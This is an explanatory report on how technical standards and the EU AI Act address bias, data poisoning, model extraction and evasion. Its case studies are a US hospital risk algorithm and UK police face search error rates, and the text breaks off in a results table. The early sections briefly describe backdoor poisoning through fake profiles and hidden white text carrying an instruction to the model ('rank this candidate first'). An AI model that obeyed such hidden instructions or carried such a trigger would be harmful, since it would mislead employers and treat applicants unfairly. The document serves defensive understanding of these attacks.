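# Bias, data poisoning, model extraction and evasion: what technical standards can require of AI systems

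## The four failures and the kinds of requirement a standard can make

Technical standards for artificial intelligence (AI) are documents in which committees of experts agree how organisations should build, test and describe AI systems. Much of this work concerns trustworthiness, which means whether people can rely on a system to do what they expect, even when somebody is trying to make it fail. Four failures recur in this work. A system can treat groups of people unequally (bias) or learn from data that an attacker has planted (poisoning). Someone can also copy a system by sending it enough queries (extraction), or alter an input to make it give a wrong output (evasion).

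All four failures are related to how developers build AI systems. Developers use a training procedure that adjusts millions or billions of numbers, the model's parameters, until the model's outputs match a large set of examples. They don't write the rules one by one. They mostly can't tell from the parameters what the model will do with a new input, so they have to test it and know where the examples came from.

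### Four ways to go wrong with one tool

A hypothetical software company sells a tool that sorts job applications. It builds the tool by taking a language model that someone else trained and published, then training it further on 100,000 old applications, each marked with whether the employer hired the applicant. The tool reads a CV and returns a score from 0 to 100, and employers interview everyone who scores above 60. Under the EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, the software company is the provider because it develops the system and sells it under its own name, and the employer is the deployer because it uses the system under its own authority. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists CV-sorting software for recruitment among the "high-risk" uses, which are subject to the law's main duties.

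**Bias** is a systematic difference in how a system treats some people, groups or objects compared with others. The definition is deliberately neutral, so it includes justified differences, such as scoring trained nurses above untrained applicants for a nursing post. Bias is unwanted when it is unjustified or unlawful. For example, if a hiring tool learns from the decisions of employers who seldom hired people who had spent two years away from work, it will mark down such gaps. Because women take more parental leave than men, it will mark down women more often, even if the data doesn't record anyone's sex.

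**Data poisoning** means planting or altering training data so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. Suppose the provider adds career profiles from the public web to its old applications. A dishonest training school publishes several hundred fake profiles, all of which mention its worthless certificate and end in excellent jobs. After the next round of training, any CV with that certificate scores above 60. Engineers call this planted behaviour a backdoor. It appears only when the input contains a chosen signal, called the trigger, which here is the certificate. The tool treats every other CV as before, so an ordinary accuracy test will probably miss the backdoor. **Model poisoning** can have the same effect even if the provider's own data is clean, because the attacker tampers with the published language model that the provider started from.

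**Model extraction** means recovering a model's parameters, or copying its behaviour, by sending it queries and studying the answers. For example, a competitor could open a customer account, submit 50,000 made-up CVs and train its own model on the scores. Training one model on another's outputs is called distillation, and companies often do it with their own models. It becomes extraction when the model's owner has not given permission.

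**Evasion** means altering an input at the time of use so that a trained model gets it wrong. For example, an applicant pastes the whole job advertisement into the margin of a CV in white letters on a white page. The recruiter can't see the added text, but the tool rates the CV as a perfect match. An input deliberately altered to cause an error is called an adversarial example.

The boundaries of these definitions are less clear than the examples suggest. CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a draft European cybersecurity standard numbered prEN 18282, has a definition of data poisoning that also covers data a system looks up while running, long after training. Its definition of an adversarial example is narrower than the one above, because the alteration must be small compared with a typical input. A photograph with a little noise added fits that definition, but a CV with an entire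 advertisement hidden in it hardly does. If the hidden text is an instruction to the language model ("rank this candidate first"), the draft calls it indirect prompt injection. The draft lists extraction as one of several confidentiality attacks, alongside model inversion (reconstructing training data from a model's outputs) and membership inference (working out whether a given person's record was in the training data). A provider that tests against one of these attacks learns little about the others, so it matters which of them a requirement names.

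### Where each failure enters, and whether anyone meant it

The tool's life has roughly four stages: the provider collects data, trains the model and releases the tool, and employers use it. Bias can enter at any of them. The old applications may include few from people over fifty; "was hired" may be a poor stand-in for "was good at the job"; the provider may pick a cut-off score that disadvantages one group more than others; recruiters may trust a low score more readily when it confirms what they already thought. Data poisoning enters during collection, and model poisoning enters when the provider picks a component to train from, though neither does any harm until the tool is used. Extraction and evasion usually require a released tool that answers queries. A provider can still simulate an evasion attack before release, but extraction is harder to catch in advance because the sign of it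 is a pattern of queries over weeks.

Accidents can produce nearly the same symptoms as attacks. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that both adversarial and non-adversarial causes can change a model's outputs in unintended ways, by acting on the model, its inputs or its training data. A clerk who swaps two columns of labels corrupts the training data much as a poisoner would. A CV in an odd two-column layout can distort the tool's output as badly as white text does.

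Accidental errors and attacks differ in how often the error occurs. A tester can estimate the frequency of an accidental error from a representative sample. If the tool misreads one CV in 10,000, most employers can tolerate that. But an attacker can look for that one CV and then send it every day. So a good average result on ordinary inputs is evidence about accidents but only weak evidence about attacks. Bias is mostly accidental, although a poisoner can also introduce it deliberately.

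Anyone who claims that a system resists attack must therefore describe the attacker. The usual vocabulary for this comes from *Adversarial Machine Learning* (AI 100-2 E2025), published in 2025 by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST sorts attacks partly by the stage of learning at which they happen and partly by three attributes of the attacker.

An attacker may want to make the system useless for everybody (which NIST calls an availability breakdown), make it give particular wrong answers (an integrity violation), or get information out of it about the data or the model (a privacy compromise, which includes model extraction). For models that generate text or images, NIST adds a fourth goal, getting round the provider's restrictions on their use. The attacker may control some of the training data, the model or the inputs, or may only be able to send queries.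 The attacker's knowledge ranges from everything about the model, including its parameters (white-box), through partial knowledge (grey-box), to almost nothing (black-box).

The training school in the example wants particular wrong answers, controls a small part of the training data and may know nothing about the model. The applicant wants one wrong answer and controls one input. The competitor wants information and can only query the model. These attacks can be combined. Once the competitor has a decent copy of the model, anyone who holds the copy can practise evasion on it in private, with close to white-box knowledge, and then try the result on the original. Testers often assume a white-box attacker even when no real attacker would have the parameters, because that is closer to the worst case.

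### Counting right and wrong decisions

Measurements of both bias and evasion usually start from the same small table. In this example, 100 people apply for a job that 40 of them could do well and 60 could not. A "positive" is whatever the system is looking for, here a suitable applicant.

| | Tool selects | Tool rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Suited (40) | 30 right (true positives) | 10 wrong (false negatives) |
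| Not suited (60) | 6 wrong (false positives) | 54 right (true negatives) |

The selection rate is the share of a group that the system selects (36 of 100, or 36%). The false positive rate is the share of unsuited people that it wrongly selects (6 of 60, or 10%). The false negative rate is the share of suited people that it wrongly rejects (10 of 40, or 25%). The false positive rate is easy to confuse with the share of *selected* people who are unsuited (6 of 36, or about 17%).

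Now split the same 100 people into two groups of 50, with 20 suited applicants in each.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Suited applicants selected | 18 of 20 | 12 of 20 |
| Unsuited applicants selected | 3 of 30 | 3 of 30 |
| Selection rate | 42% | 30% |
| False positive rate | 10% | 10% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |

The totals are the same as in the first table, but a suited person in group B is four times as likely to be turned away as one in group A. Neither the overall false negative rate of 25% nor the false positive rates reveal this difference. Selection rates can also differ when error rates are the same. If only 10 people in group B were suited and the tool made errors at group A's 10% rates, it would select 9 suited and 4 unsuited people from group B, a selection rate of 26% against 42% for group A. Which gap counts as unwanted bias depends on the choice of fairness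 metric, which can't be settled by arithmetic.

An employer can always compute a selection rate, because it knows whom it selected. To compute error rates, it also needs to know how well each applicant would have done the job, which it never learns for those it rejected. It has to rely on a substitute, such as the judgments of a panel of recruiters, and these may share the bias of the old data.

Evasion tests can also use the false positive rate. The tester takes the CVs of unsuited applicants, alters them as an attacker would, and recalculates the rate. If it rises from 10% to 70%, the tool is easy to fool.

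### What a standard is, and who writes it

A standard is a document that gives rules or guidance for repeated use and is approved by a recognised body after its members reach broad agreement. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) jointly write international standards for AI. Europe's three recognised bodies are CEN, CENELEC (for electrotechnical standards) and ETSI (for telecommunications). According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, CEN and CENELEC set up a joint AI committee, JTC 21, in June 2021, which experts from industry, society and academia join through their national standards bodies. NIST's documents on AI, by contrast, are voluntary guidance from one government's agency, although committees elsewhere borrow from them freely.

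Standards writers give a few words fixed meanings. "Shall" marks a requirement, which anyone claiming to follow the standard must meet. "Should" marks a recommendation, which they may decline and still conform. "May" gives permission, and "can" states a possibility. Committees take these distinctions seriously. When CEN-CENELEC copied the AI Act's definition of an AI system into its cybersecurity draft, it changed the law's "may" to "can". A "shall" in a standard binds only those who claim conformity, whether by choice or because a contract or law obliges them to.

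What can follow the "shall" varies a good deal, and it helps to separate four kinds of requirement.

- A *process* to follow: before each round of training, the provider shall look for groups with few examples in the data.
- A *test method*: the provider shall compute the false negative rate for each group on applications that it kept out of training and that two recruiters have judged independently.
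- A *pass mark*: the false negative rates of any two groups shall differ by no more than 5 percentage points.
- A *record* to keep: for each batch of data and each outside component, the provider shall note where it came from, when it arrived and what anyone changed (a provenance record).

The screening tool, with false negative rates of 10% and 40%, misses the pass mark by a wide margin, but it could still meet the other three kinds of requirement. A provider can check for groups with too little data, find one and go ahead anyway. It can also run the test and simply file the result. Process requirements are the easiest to apply to every kind of system, but meeting them is the weakest evidence about any particular system.

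A pass mark depends heavily on the test method, even though it looks like a stronger requirement. With only 20 suited people in each group, a different result for one person changes that group's rate by 5 points, which is the entire permitted margin. A rough 95% interval for the true gap in the example runs from about 5 to 55 points. Without a rule on the size and origin of the test sample, a provider could draw small samples until one passed. Pass marks are also easier to write for bias, where the rates are at least well defined, than for extraction. Every useful answer reveals a little about the model, so a standard has to limit how good a copy an attacker can make with a given number of queries.

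Records help a provider investigate a failure but do not prevent it. Once somebody discovers the training school's trick, the provider can use them to work out which batch of profiles contained it and which versions of the tool were trained on that batch. A single standard can include all four kinds of requirement. The cybersecurity draft, for example, has separate clauses for processes, testing, acceptance criteria and documentation.

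Researchers on discrimination and researchers on computer security used to study bias and the attacks separately, with their own conferences and vocabularies. ISO/IEC TR 24028, *Overview of trustworthiness in artificial intelligence* (2020), was an early document to cover both. It includes data poisoning, adversarial attacks, model stealing and bias in a single survey of vulnerabilities, threats and challenges. It is a technical report (TR), a type of document that informs and contains no requirements, so nobody can conform to it. In Europe, the drafting has since separated the two subjects again. CEN-CENELEC notes in its cybersecurity draft that the draft does not replace requirements on data governance or fundamental rights.

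### How a European standard gets legal force

EU product law can give voluntary standards legal weight. Since 1985, as the Commission explained to the European Ombudsman, legislators have limited such laws to "essential requirements" and left the technical detail to standards. The Commission formally asks the European standards bodies for a standard. They draft it, and the Commission checks it against the law and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. A European standard written in response to such a request is called a harmonised standard. Commission staff attend JTC 21 meetings as observers and advisers but don't write the text.

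Once the reference is in the Official Journal, a product that follows the standard has a presumption of conformity, which means the law assumes that it meets the matching legal requirement. The European Commission says this shifts the burden of proof, since an authority that doubts the product now has to show what is wrong with it. The provider can still ignore the standard and prove compliance some other way, at its own expense and risk. Under the first paragraph of artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 40*, the presumption holds only "to the extent that those standards cover those requirements or obligations".

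Two articles of the AI Act contain the requirements that matter most for the four failures. The first covers data. Under the amended text on the European Commission's *Article 10* page, a provider of a high-risk system that learns from data must examine its data sets for biases likely to harm health and safety, damage fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. It must also take "appropriate measures" to detect, prevent and mitigate those biases. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible", complete and free of errors. The provider's data practices must also cover the origin of the data. Although the article is about quality and bias, this last requirement is the one that would help most against the fake career profiles.

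Checking for bias can require knowing who belongs to which group, and EU data protection law restricts the use of sensitive data such as ethnic origin, religion or health. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a July 2026 amending law nicknamed the Digital Omnibus on AI, adds Article 4a, which exceptionally allows providers of high-risk systems to process such data to find and correct bias if no other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would suffice. They must also protect the data, keep it from other parties and delete it once they have corrected the bias. The article gives the same permission to deployers, and to providers of systems outside the high-risk class, but does not require them to look for bias.

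The European Commission's *Article 15* covers attacks. Its fourth paragraph deals with errors and faults, and also with one form of bias. If the screening tool keeps learning after its release, the people it selects become the next round's examples of good hires, and a small initial bias can grow. Providers must eliminate or reduce the risk of such feedback loops as far as possible. The fifth paragraph deals with adversaries. High-risk systems must withstand attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter their use, outputs or performance. The technical solutions must include, "where appropriate", measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for data poisoning, model poisoning, adversarial examples, confidentiality attacks and model flaws.

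The list does not name extraction but covers it as a confidentiality attack, which is also how CEN-CENELEC's draft classifies it. The wording leaves it unclear whether an applicant who doctors a CV is an unauthorised third party, since applicants are entitled to submit CVs, but the separate mention of inputs "designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake" suggests that lawmakers meant to cover the case. The Joint Research Centre's *Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence in the AI Act*, a report by the Commission's in-house scientists on the 2021 proposal for the law, interprets the cybersecurity requirement as applying to the whole system, not just the model. On that reading, a provider could counter the white-text trick with a filter that removes invisible text before it reaches the model.

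Neither Article 10 nor Article 15 sets a pass mark. A provider must reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and must declare the accuracy figures in the instructions for use. The declaration is a duty to keep and publish a record. The short summaries that the Commission prints above the two articles are less exact than the law. The summary of Article 15 uses "should" where the law has "shall" for resilience, and the summary of Article 10 omits the law's qualification of the requirement that data be free of errors. The Commission warns that the summaries have no legal force.

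Neither article applies yet. Regulation 2026/1744 moved the start to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products, such as medical devices, that the EU safety laws in Annex I already cover. A system on the market before the relevant date comes under the rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards. However, providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. An unchanged CV tool on sale to private employers in November 2027 may therefore never have to comply with Articles 10 and 15.

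The legislators gave the lateness of the standards as one reason for the delay. The Commission first requested them in May 2023 with a deadline of April 2025, according to a presentation from the Council of the European Union, and then had to issue a new request. The first standard in support of the Act, EN 18286, came out fifteen months after the original deadline. It covers quality management systems, the procedures and responsibilities by which a company controls its own work. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as setting requirements for how AI providers in any sector define, implement and maintain a quality management system. The Commission then cited the standard in the Official Journal, and Digital Policy Alert, a service that tracks regulation, dates its entry into force to 14 October 2026.

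Of the four kinds of requirement, EN 18286 mainly sets process requirements. Following it gives a provider a recognised way to show that its development is orderly, but no presumption that its data meet Article 10 or that its tool withstands the attacks in Article 15. The draft standard for those attacks, prEN 18282, went out for comment in May 2026 with a warning on its cover that it "is not a European Standard".

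## A hospital algorithm that predicted cost instead of illness

In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied a commercial algorithm that helped hospitals across the United States choose patients for "high-risk care management", a programme that gives people with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so hospitals rank their patients by a risk score. By industry estimates, tools of this type score roughly 200 million people in the United States each year. The study predates all the AI standards described above, but the researchers had the algorithm's inputs and outputs, as well as its training target, which outsiders rarely learn. The algorithm did not use race as an input, yet Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score.

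### Comparing patients with the same score

The researchers used records from a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. Their main sample had 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as White, all of them insured. Each patient received a new score every year, which gave 11,929 yearly records for Black patients and 88,080 for White patients. The hospital automatically put forward anyone who scored above the 97th percentile and asked primary care doctors to consider anyone above the 55th.

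At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8. Laboratory results and blood pressure readings also showed that, at equal scores, Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia, and higher cholesterol.

The researchers ran a simulation to estimate how much this affected places on the programme. They swapped a White patient just above the threshold with a sicker Black patient below it, and repeated this until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The share of Black patients in the group put forward automatically rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation used old records and relied on the illnesses that patients turned out to have, which no algorithm can predict perfectly, so a real replacement algorithm would probably raise the share by less.

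### How a model that ignores race can disadvantage one

The algorithm used a year of insurance claims data (age, sex, type of insurance, diagnoses, procedures, medicines and detailed costs) to predict a patient's total medical spending in the following year. Hospitals then used predicted spending as a measure of need. Spending was a proxy variable, something easy to measure that stands in for what one wants to know. It was a plausible choice because sicker people get more care on average.

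But people only generate costs if they get treatment. Among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, care for Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than care for White patients. Black patients had lower costs for inpatient surgery and outpatient specialists, and higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis. Obermeyer and colleagues list possible reasons from earlier research, including transport, work and childcare, distrust of the health system, and doctors' own prejudices. They can't separate the effects of these with their data, although lack of insurance can't be the reason.

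Suppose two patients have the same four chronic conditions. The first sees specialists, has a planned operation and costs $10,000. The second can't get time off work, misses appointments and costs $8,200. Even without race as an input, the model gives the second patient a lower score, because fewer visits and smaller bills this year are good evidence of smaller bills next year. The lower score is right as a prediction of cost, but the second patient would have to become sicker than the first to get the same score.

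The researchers tested this through calibration, which is one of several fairness metrics that can conflict with one another. A score R is calibrated between Black (B) and White (W) patients if

E[Y | R, W] = E[Y | R, B],

that is, if patients with the same score have the same average outcome Y whichever group they belong to. When Y is cost, the equation nearly holds. At the median score, Black patients cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995, and in the top 5% the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. When Y is illness, the equation fails badly. More accurate predictions of cost wouldn't have helped, since the gap in spending was real.

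### Retraining on other targets

If the target caused the problem, changing it should change which patients get the highest scores. The researchers trained three new models on a random two-thirds of their data and tested them on the remaining third. The models used the same method, left out race, and differed only in their target: total cost, avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays), or the number of chronic conditions that flared up in the year. For patients at or above the 97th percentile of each model's score, the table shows their share of each outcome and the percentage who were Black.

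| Model's target | Total costs | Avoidable costs | Active chronic conditions | Black patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting chronic conditions instead of total cost nearly doubles the share of Black patients. It also captures 4.4 percentage points less of total costs, which is a drawback for a hospital that only wants to find its most expensive patients. However, care management works mainly by preventing the crises that put people in hospital. Even a hospital that cared only about money would therefore have had good reason to predict avoidable cost, and that alone would have raised the Black share by half.

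Doctors' enrolment decisions did little to correct for the bias in the scores. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who joined the programme. Random choice among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and the difference was not statistically significant in the researchers' test (P = 0.83). Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health within each band of scores would have given 26.9%.

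In other settings, human review can substantially change the outcome. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) reports on a pilot in which Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, used AI to help decide whether to approve treatments in advance. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and the approval rate rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed them. Overall rates like these don't show whether the AI's mistakes fell more heavily on one group.

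The algorithm was Impact Pro, sold by Optum, according to PBS's *Racially-biased medical algorithm prioritizes white patients over black patients*. Optum belongs to UnitedHealth Group. After the study, the algorithm's maker repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 commercially insured patients and found the same problem. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. The maker and the researchers then tried a prediction target that combined health with cost, which cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758. This was an experiment, and the researchers described an improved product as a goal for later development.

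UnitedHealth publicly replied that the model was "highly predictive of cost, which is what it was designed to do", as quoted in Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm*. This was accurate but didn't answer the criticism. Government Technology reported that New York's financial and health regulators wrote to the company on 25 October 2019, telling it to show that the algorithm was not discriminatory or stop using it.

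### Where bias comes from

ISO/IEC's technical report TR 24027, *Bias in AI systems and AI aided decision making*, came out two years later, in 2021. It sorts the sources of unwanted bias into human cognitive biases, data bias and engineering decisions. The hospital case involves most of these, to different degrees.

The human biases include automation bias (trusting a machine's output too readily), confirmation bias, societal bias and "requirements bias", which enters when people decide what a system should do. The decision to treat cost as need is mainly an example of requirements bias. Automation bias may explain why doctors changed so little, but the numbers don't prove this, because doctors also had to work within the programme's eligibility rules.

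The data biases include non-representative sampling, faulty labels, missing features and careless aggregation. A label is the recorded answer a model learns to predict. Sampling can't explain the retraining results, because all three models learned from the same patients. Missing features can't explain them either. The claims did not record who lacked a car or couldn't leave work, but adding that information to a model of cost would only have made it better at predicting low bills for people who struggle to reach a doctor.

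The hospital's averages could have misled anyone who checked them. Black patients in the sample cost more overall than White patients ($8,442 against $7,540 a year) because they were sicker, with an average of 1.90 active conditions against 1.20, but they cost less than White patients who were equally ill. This is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern in pooled data reverses once an analyst compares like with like. ISO/IEC give the paradox its own heading.

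The main fault in the hospital's case was the choice to predict cost, not an engineering decision such as how to construct the inputs, which algorithm to use or how to tune it. Later papers haven't always classified it that way. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* (2022) classifies the cost example as label bias, while *Toward equitable digital health* (2026) classifies it as a problem of feature selection, meaning the choice of inputs. A developer who followed the second classification might delete past costs from the inputs but still predict future cost from diagnoses and procedures, which would leave the fault in place.

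NIST uses a different set of categories. Its *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (2022) starts from the statistical meaning of bias, a systematic distortion that makes a result unrepresentative, unlike random errors, which average out. The agency considers this too narrow and adds systemic bias and human bias. According to Digital Watch's summary, *Socio-technical approach is needed to mitigate bias in AI, NIST report argues*, systemic bias results from institutions that operate in ways that disadvantage certain groups, and human bias includes how people fill in missing information, for instance by judging somebody from their neighbourhood.

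The hospital's score predicted cost with almost no statistical bias, so a developer who checked only for that kind of bias would have found little to fix. The systemic bias was in who got treatment, and the human bias was in accepting cost as a measure of illness.

### Treating bias before, during and after training

A later document, ISO/IEC TS 12791, *Treatment of unwanted bias in classification and regression machine learning tasks* (2024), covers remedies for bias in models that sort cases into classes or predict a number. It would therefore apply to both the CV tool and the hospital's algorithm. CEN approved it in October 2024 as a technical specification for provisional use, initially for three years. After two years, CEN and CENELEC ask their members whether to turn it into a full European standard, so they are due to ask about now.

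The specification follows a system's life from inception to disposal, and separates techniques that work on data from those that work on the algorithm and its training. Researchers usually divide the same techniques by whether developers apply them before, during or after training.

Before training, developers can collect more records, correct labels or reweight the data. Reweighting makes some examples count for more than others. Each case gets the weight

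w = P(group) × P(outcome) / P(group and outcome).

The top of the fraction is how common the combination would be if group and outcome were unrelated, and the bottom is how common it actually is. Suppose the CV tool's provider has 1,000 old applications, 800 from men and 200 from women, and employers hired 180 of the men and 20 of the women.

| | Records | Expected share | Actual share | Weight | Weighted total |
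|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men, hired | 180 | 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.89 | 160 |
| Men, not hired | 620 | 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 | 0.62 | 1.03 | 640 |
| Women, hired | 20 | 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 | 0.02 | 2.00 | 40 |
| Women, not hired | 180 | 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.89 | 160 |

In the original data, employers hired 22.5% of the men and 10% of the women. After weighting, both rates are 20%, and each woman who got a job counts twice. The model can no longer improve its predictions just by inferring which applicants are women. But the method does not correct the labels. If an employer wrongly rejected a good applicant, the record still counts as a rejection, with a slightly different weight.

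The same reweighting method could have made the hospital's algorithm worse. Black patients accounted for 11.9% of the yearly records but 17.7% of those above the automatic threshold. Since the scores tracked cost about equally well in both groups, Black patients' share of the cases with high actual costs was probably not far from 17.7%. The formula simplifies to the group's share of all records divided by its share of the cases with that outcome, so the method would have given a high-cost Black patient a weight of about 0.119 / 0.177, or 0.67. Reweighting would have pushed the two groups towards equal rates of high cost even though Black patients were much sicker.

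During training, developers can add a penalty for unequal treatment. The procedure then minimises L + λD, where L is the prediction error, D measures the gap between groups, and λ sets the weight given to that gap. If D had measured the gap in errors about cost, there would have been almost nothing to penalise, but the penalty could have worked if D had included a measure of illness.

After training, developers can adjust the scores or use a different cut-off for each group. The simulated swap of patients does the latter, lowering the cut-off for Black patients until patients at the margin are equally ill in both groups. This approach requires a measure of illness and knowledge of each patient's race at the time of the decision. A developer with that measure might as well train the model to predict illness directly, as Obermeyer and colleagues recommend. But a hospital that has bought a finished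 model usually can't retrain it, so adjusting the scores may be its only option.

### Which requirement would have caught the fault

The simplest requirement would be for the provider to record why it chose its target variable. The 2022 checklist includes a similar question, whether the prediction target is an appropriate proxy for patients' outcomes or needs. Impact Pro's maker could have given a defensible answer, because the programme was partly meant to save money and the Society of Actuaries had used cost prediction as its accuracy metric when it compared the ten most widely used algorithms. A written reason would have let buyers see and perhaps question the assumption, but it would not have revealed how large the error was or whom it harmed.

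Another candidate is a test of the scores against a second measure of need, such as chronic conditions. The provider would have found that the two correlated fairly well. In the retraining experiment, the patients ranked highest by the cost model had 10.5% of all active chronic conditions, against 14.8% for those ranked highest by a model trained to predict the conditions. That difference alone might have led a careful provider to change what the model predicted, but a less careful one would have noted a modest loss of accuracy, and nobody would have learned that much of the loss affected Black patients.

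Whether a test by group reveals bias depends on what the tester compares. Comparing predicted with actual cost would have shown almost no difference between the groups. Comparing selection rates could have misled the tester, who might have concluded that the algorithm favoured Black patients because it selected them about 1.6 times as often as White patients. The tester could not have compared error rates by group, the usual test for face recognition, because no hospital record contains a patient's true need.

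A test that combines the last two would have caught the fault. It compares the groups' need at equal scores, using a measure of need other than the target. The researchers found the fault this way, and a standard could require the test in one sentence. Getting a large enough sample is harder. A hospital with 5,000 similar patients would have about 27 Black patients above the automatic threshold, too few for a precise comparison, so the duty to run the test belongs mainly with the provider.

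This test counts only the chronic conditions that a doctor has diagnosed, and people who seldom see a doctor receive fewer diagnoses. The count can therefore share some of the cost measure's bias, in which case the true gap is larger than the test shows. The test also doesn't show whether the programme helps the sickest patients most, as hospitals assumed.

### What US rules now ask

US regulators have since written rules for tools like this one, and have begun to withdraw some of them. *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs and Activities*, a 2024 rule from the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), bars hospitals and other covered organisations from discriminating through "patient care decision support tools". They must make reasonable efforts to identify tools whose inputs measure race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability, and then to reduce the risk of discrimination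 from using them. A federal court struck down parts of the rule in October 2025, but only as far as they concerned gender identity. HHS's *Notice of Vacatur Regarding Certain Provisions* (2026) confirms that the provisions on decision tools remain in force.

The duty to look for risky tools depends on their inputs, so it is poorly suited to catching a fault in what a tool predicts. It would have covered the hospital's algorithm only because the algorithm used age and sex. A model that used only billing codes could fall outside both this duty and the duty to reduce risk, though not the general ban on discrimination. The rule also does not prescribe a test, and *Section 1557 patient care decision support tools*, a guide from the law firm McDermott, notes that the department does not specify how often organisations must assess a tool.

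Since January 2025, a separate rule has required makers of federally certified health record software to give users 31 "source attributes" of any predictive tool they supply, including its intended use, the data it learned from and how they validated it. They also have to tell users when race, sex or social circumstances are among the inputs and publish summaries of their risk management, according to ONC's *DSI Benefits for Clinicians* (2024), a guide from the office that runs the certification programme. Impact Pro's entry on race would have been empty, and so would have looked reassuring. The entry on validation would have been more useful if a hospital's purchasing committee could have learned from it that the maker had checked a measure of need only against costs.

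Both duties end on 28 December 2026. ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026) presents the wider set of changes as a way to reduce burdens on developers. According to Nonalgorithmic, ONC argued that clinicians rarely opened the source attributes during care and that the safety of algorithms was a matter for the medical device regulator and the nondiscrimination rule. Most public comments opposed removing the attributes, some on the grounds that the real readers of this information were hospitals' governance and procurement teams. Hospitals that want the information after 28 December will have to ask for it in their contracts.

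*Evaluating Algorithmic Bias in 30-Day Hospital Readmission Models* (2024) found no agreed quantitative method for routinely checking whether models already in use produce biased results.

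## Face recognition in British policing and error rates by group

Error rates by group are much easier to measure in face recognition than in health care, because testers can know who is in each photograph, while a hospital never learns a patient's true need. In December 2025 the Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, published a test of the software that police use to search the Police National Database (PND). For the test, described in *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), the National Physical Laboratory (NPL) ran searches for people who were not in its test database. At one setting, the software returned a wrong person in 9.9% of the searches for Black women and 0.1% of those for White women.

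### How a face search works

The PND holds about 19 million photographs of people in police custody, and police run around 25,000 face searches a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the test. An officer uploads a picture of an unknown person (the probe image), such as a still from CCTV or a doorbell camera. The software scores how similar the face is to the one in each custody photograph and returns the highest-scoring photographs as a list of candidates. If there is a threshold, the software leaves out any photograph that scores below it, so the list can be empty. A trained operator then compares the faces by eye and passes any likely match to an investigator.

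The right threshold depends on how high both wrong and correct matches score. Suppose a tester runs five searches for people in group A and five for people in group B, none of whom are in the database. The highest-scoring wrong match in each search gets 0.55, 0.60, 0.64, 0.68 and 0.74 for group A, and 0.63, 0.69, 0.73, 0.78 and 0.84 for group B. The tester then searches for five people who are in the database, and their own photographs score 0.79, 0.86, 0.90, 0.94 and 0.97.

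| Threshold | False positives, group A | False positives, group B | Right person found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| 0.80 | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| 0.88 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

Non-matching faces in group B score only about 0.1 higher than those in group A, but at a threshold of 0.70 this difference makes group B's false positive rate three times group A's. Raising the threshold to 0.88 removes the false positives in both groups, but the software then misses two of the five people it should have found.

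A larger database also makes a false positive more likely, because a single lookalike is enough to cause one. If a stranger's photograph passes the threshold with probability p, and the comparisons are independent, a search of N photographs returns at least one wrong candidate with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N. With p at one in 10 million, that is 1.8% for 180,000 photographs and 85% for 19 million. Real comparisons aren't independent, so these figures are only a rough guide.

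### What the laboratory tested

NPL tested Cognitec's FaceVACS-DBScan ID, version 5.5, with photographs of 401 volunteers, mostly from agencies for actors and extras, plus some police cadets under 18. The volunteers included 98 people who described themselves as Asian, 111 as Black and 168 as White. Their photographs were custody-style portraits, smartphone pictures like those officers take on the street, ordinary camera pictures and selfies. NPL mixed the reference portraits with about 180,000 real custody photographs from the Metropolitan Police, which were split equally between men and women of the three ethnic groups.

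The laboratory ran 3,513 searches for volunteers whose portrait was in the database, and 3,914 for volunteers whose portrait it had removed. Without a threshold, the software ranked the right person first in 3,510 of the 3,513. The next table covers five thresholds, with the share of searches that found the right person in the second column and false positive rates in the later columns.

| Threshold | Right person found | All | White men | White women | Asian men | Asian women | Black men | Black women |
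|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 5.3% | 3.0% | 0.4% | 9.9% |
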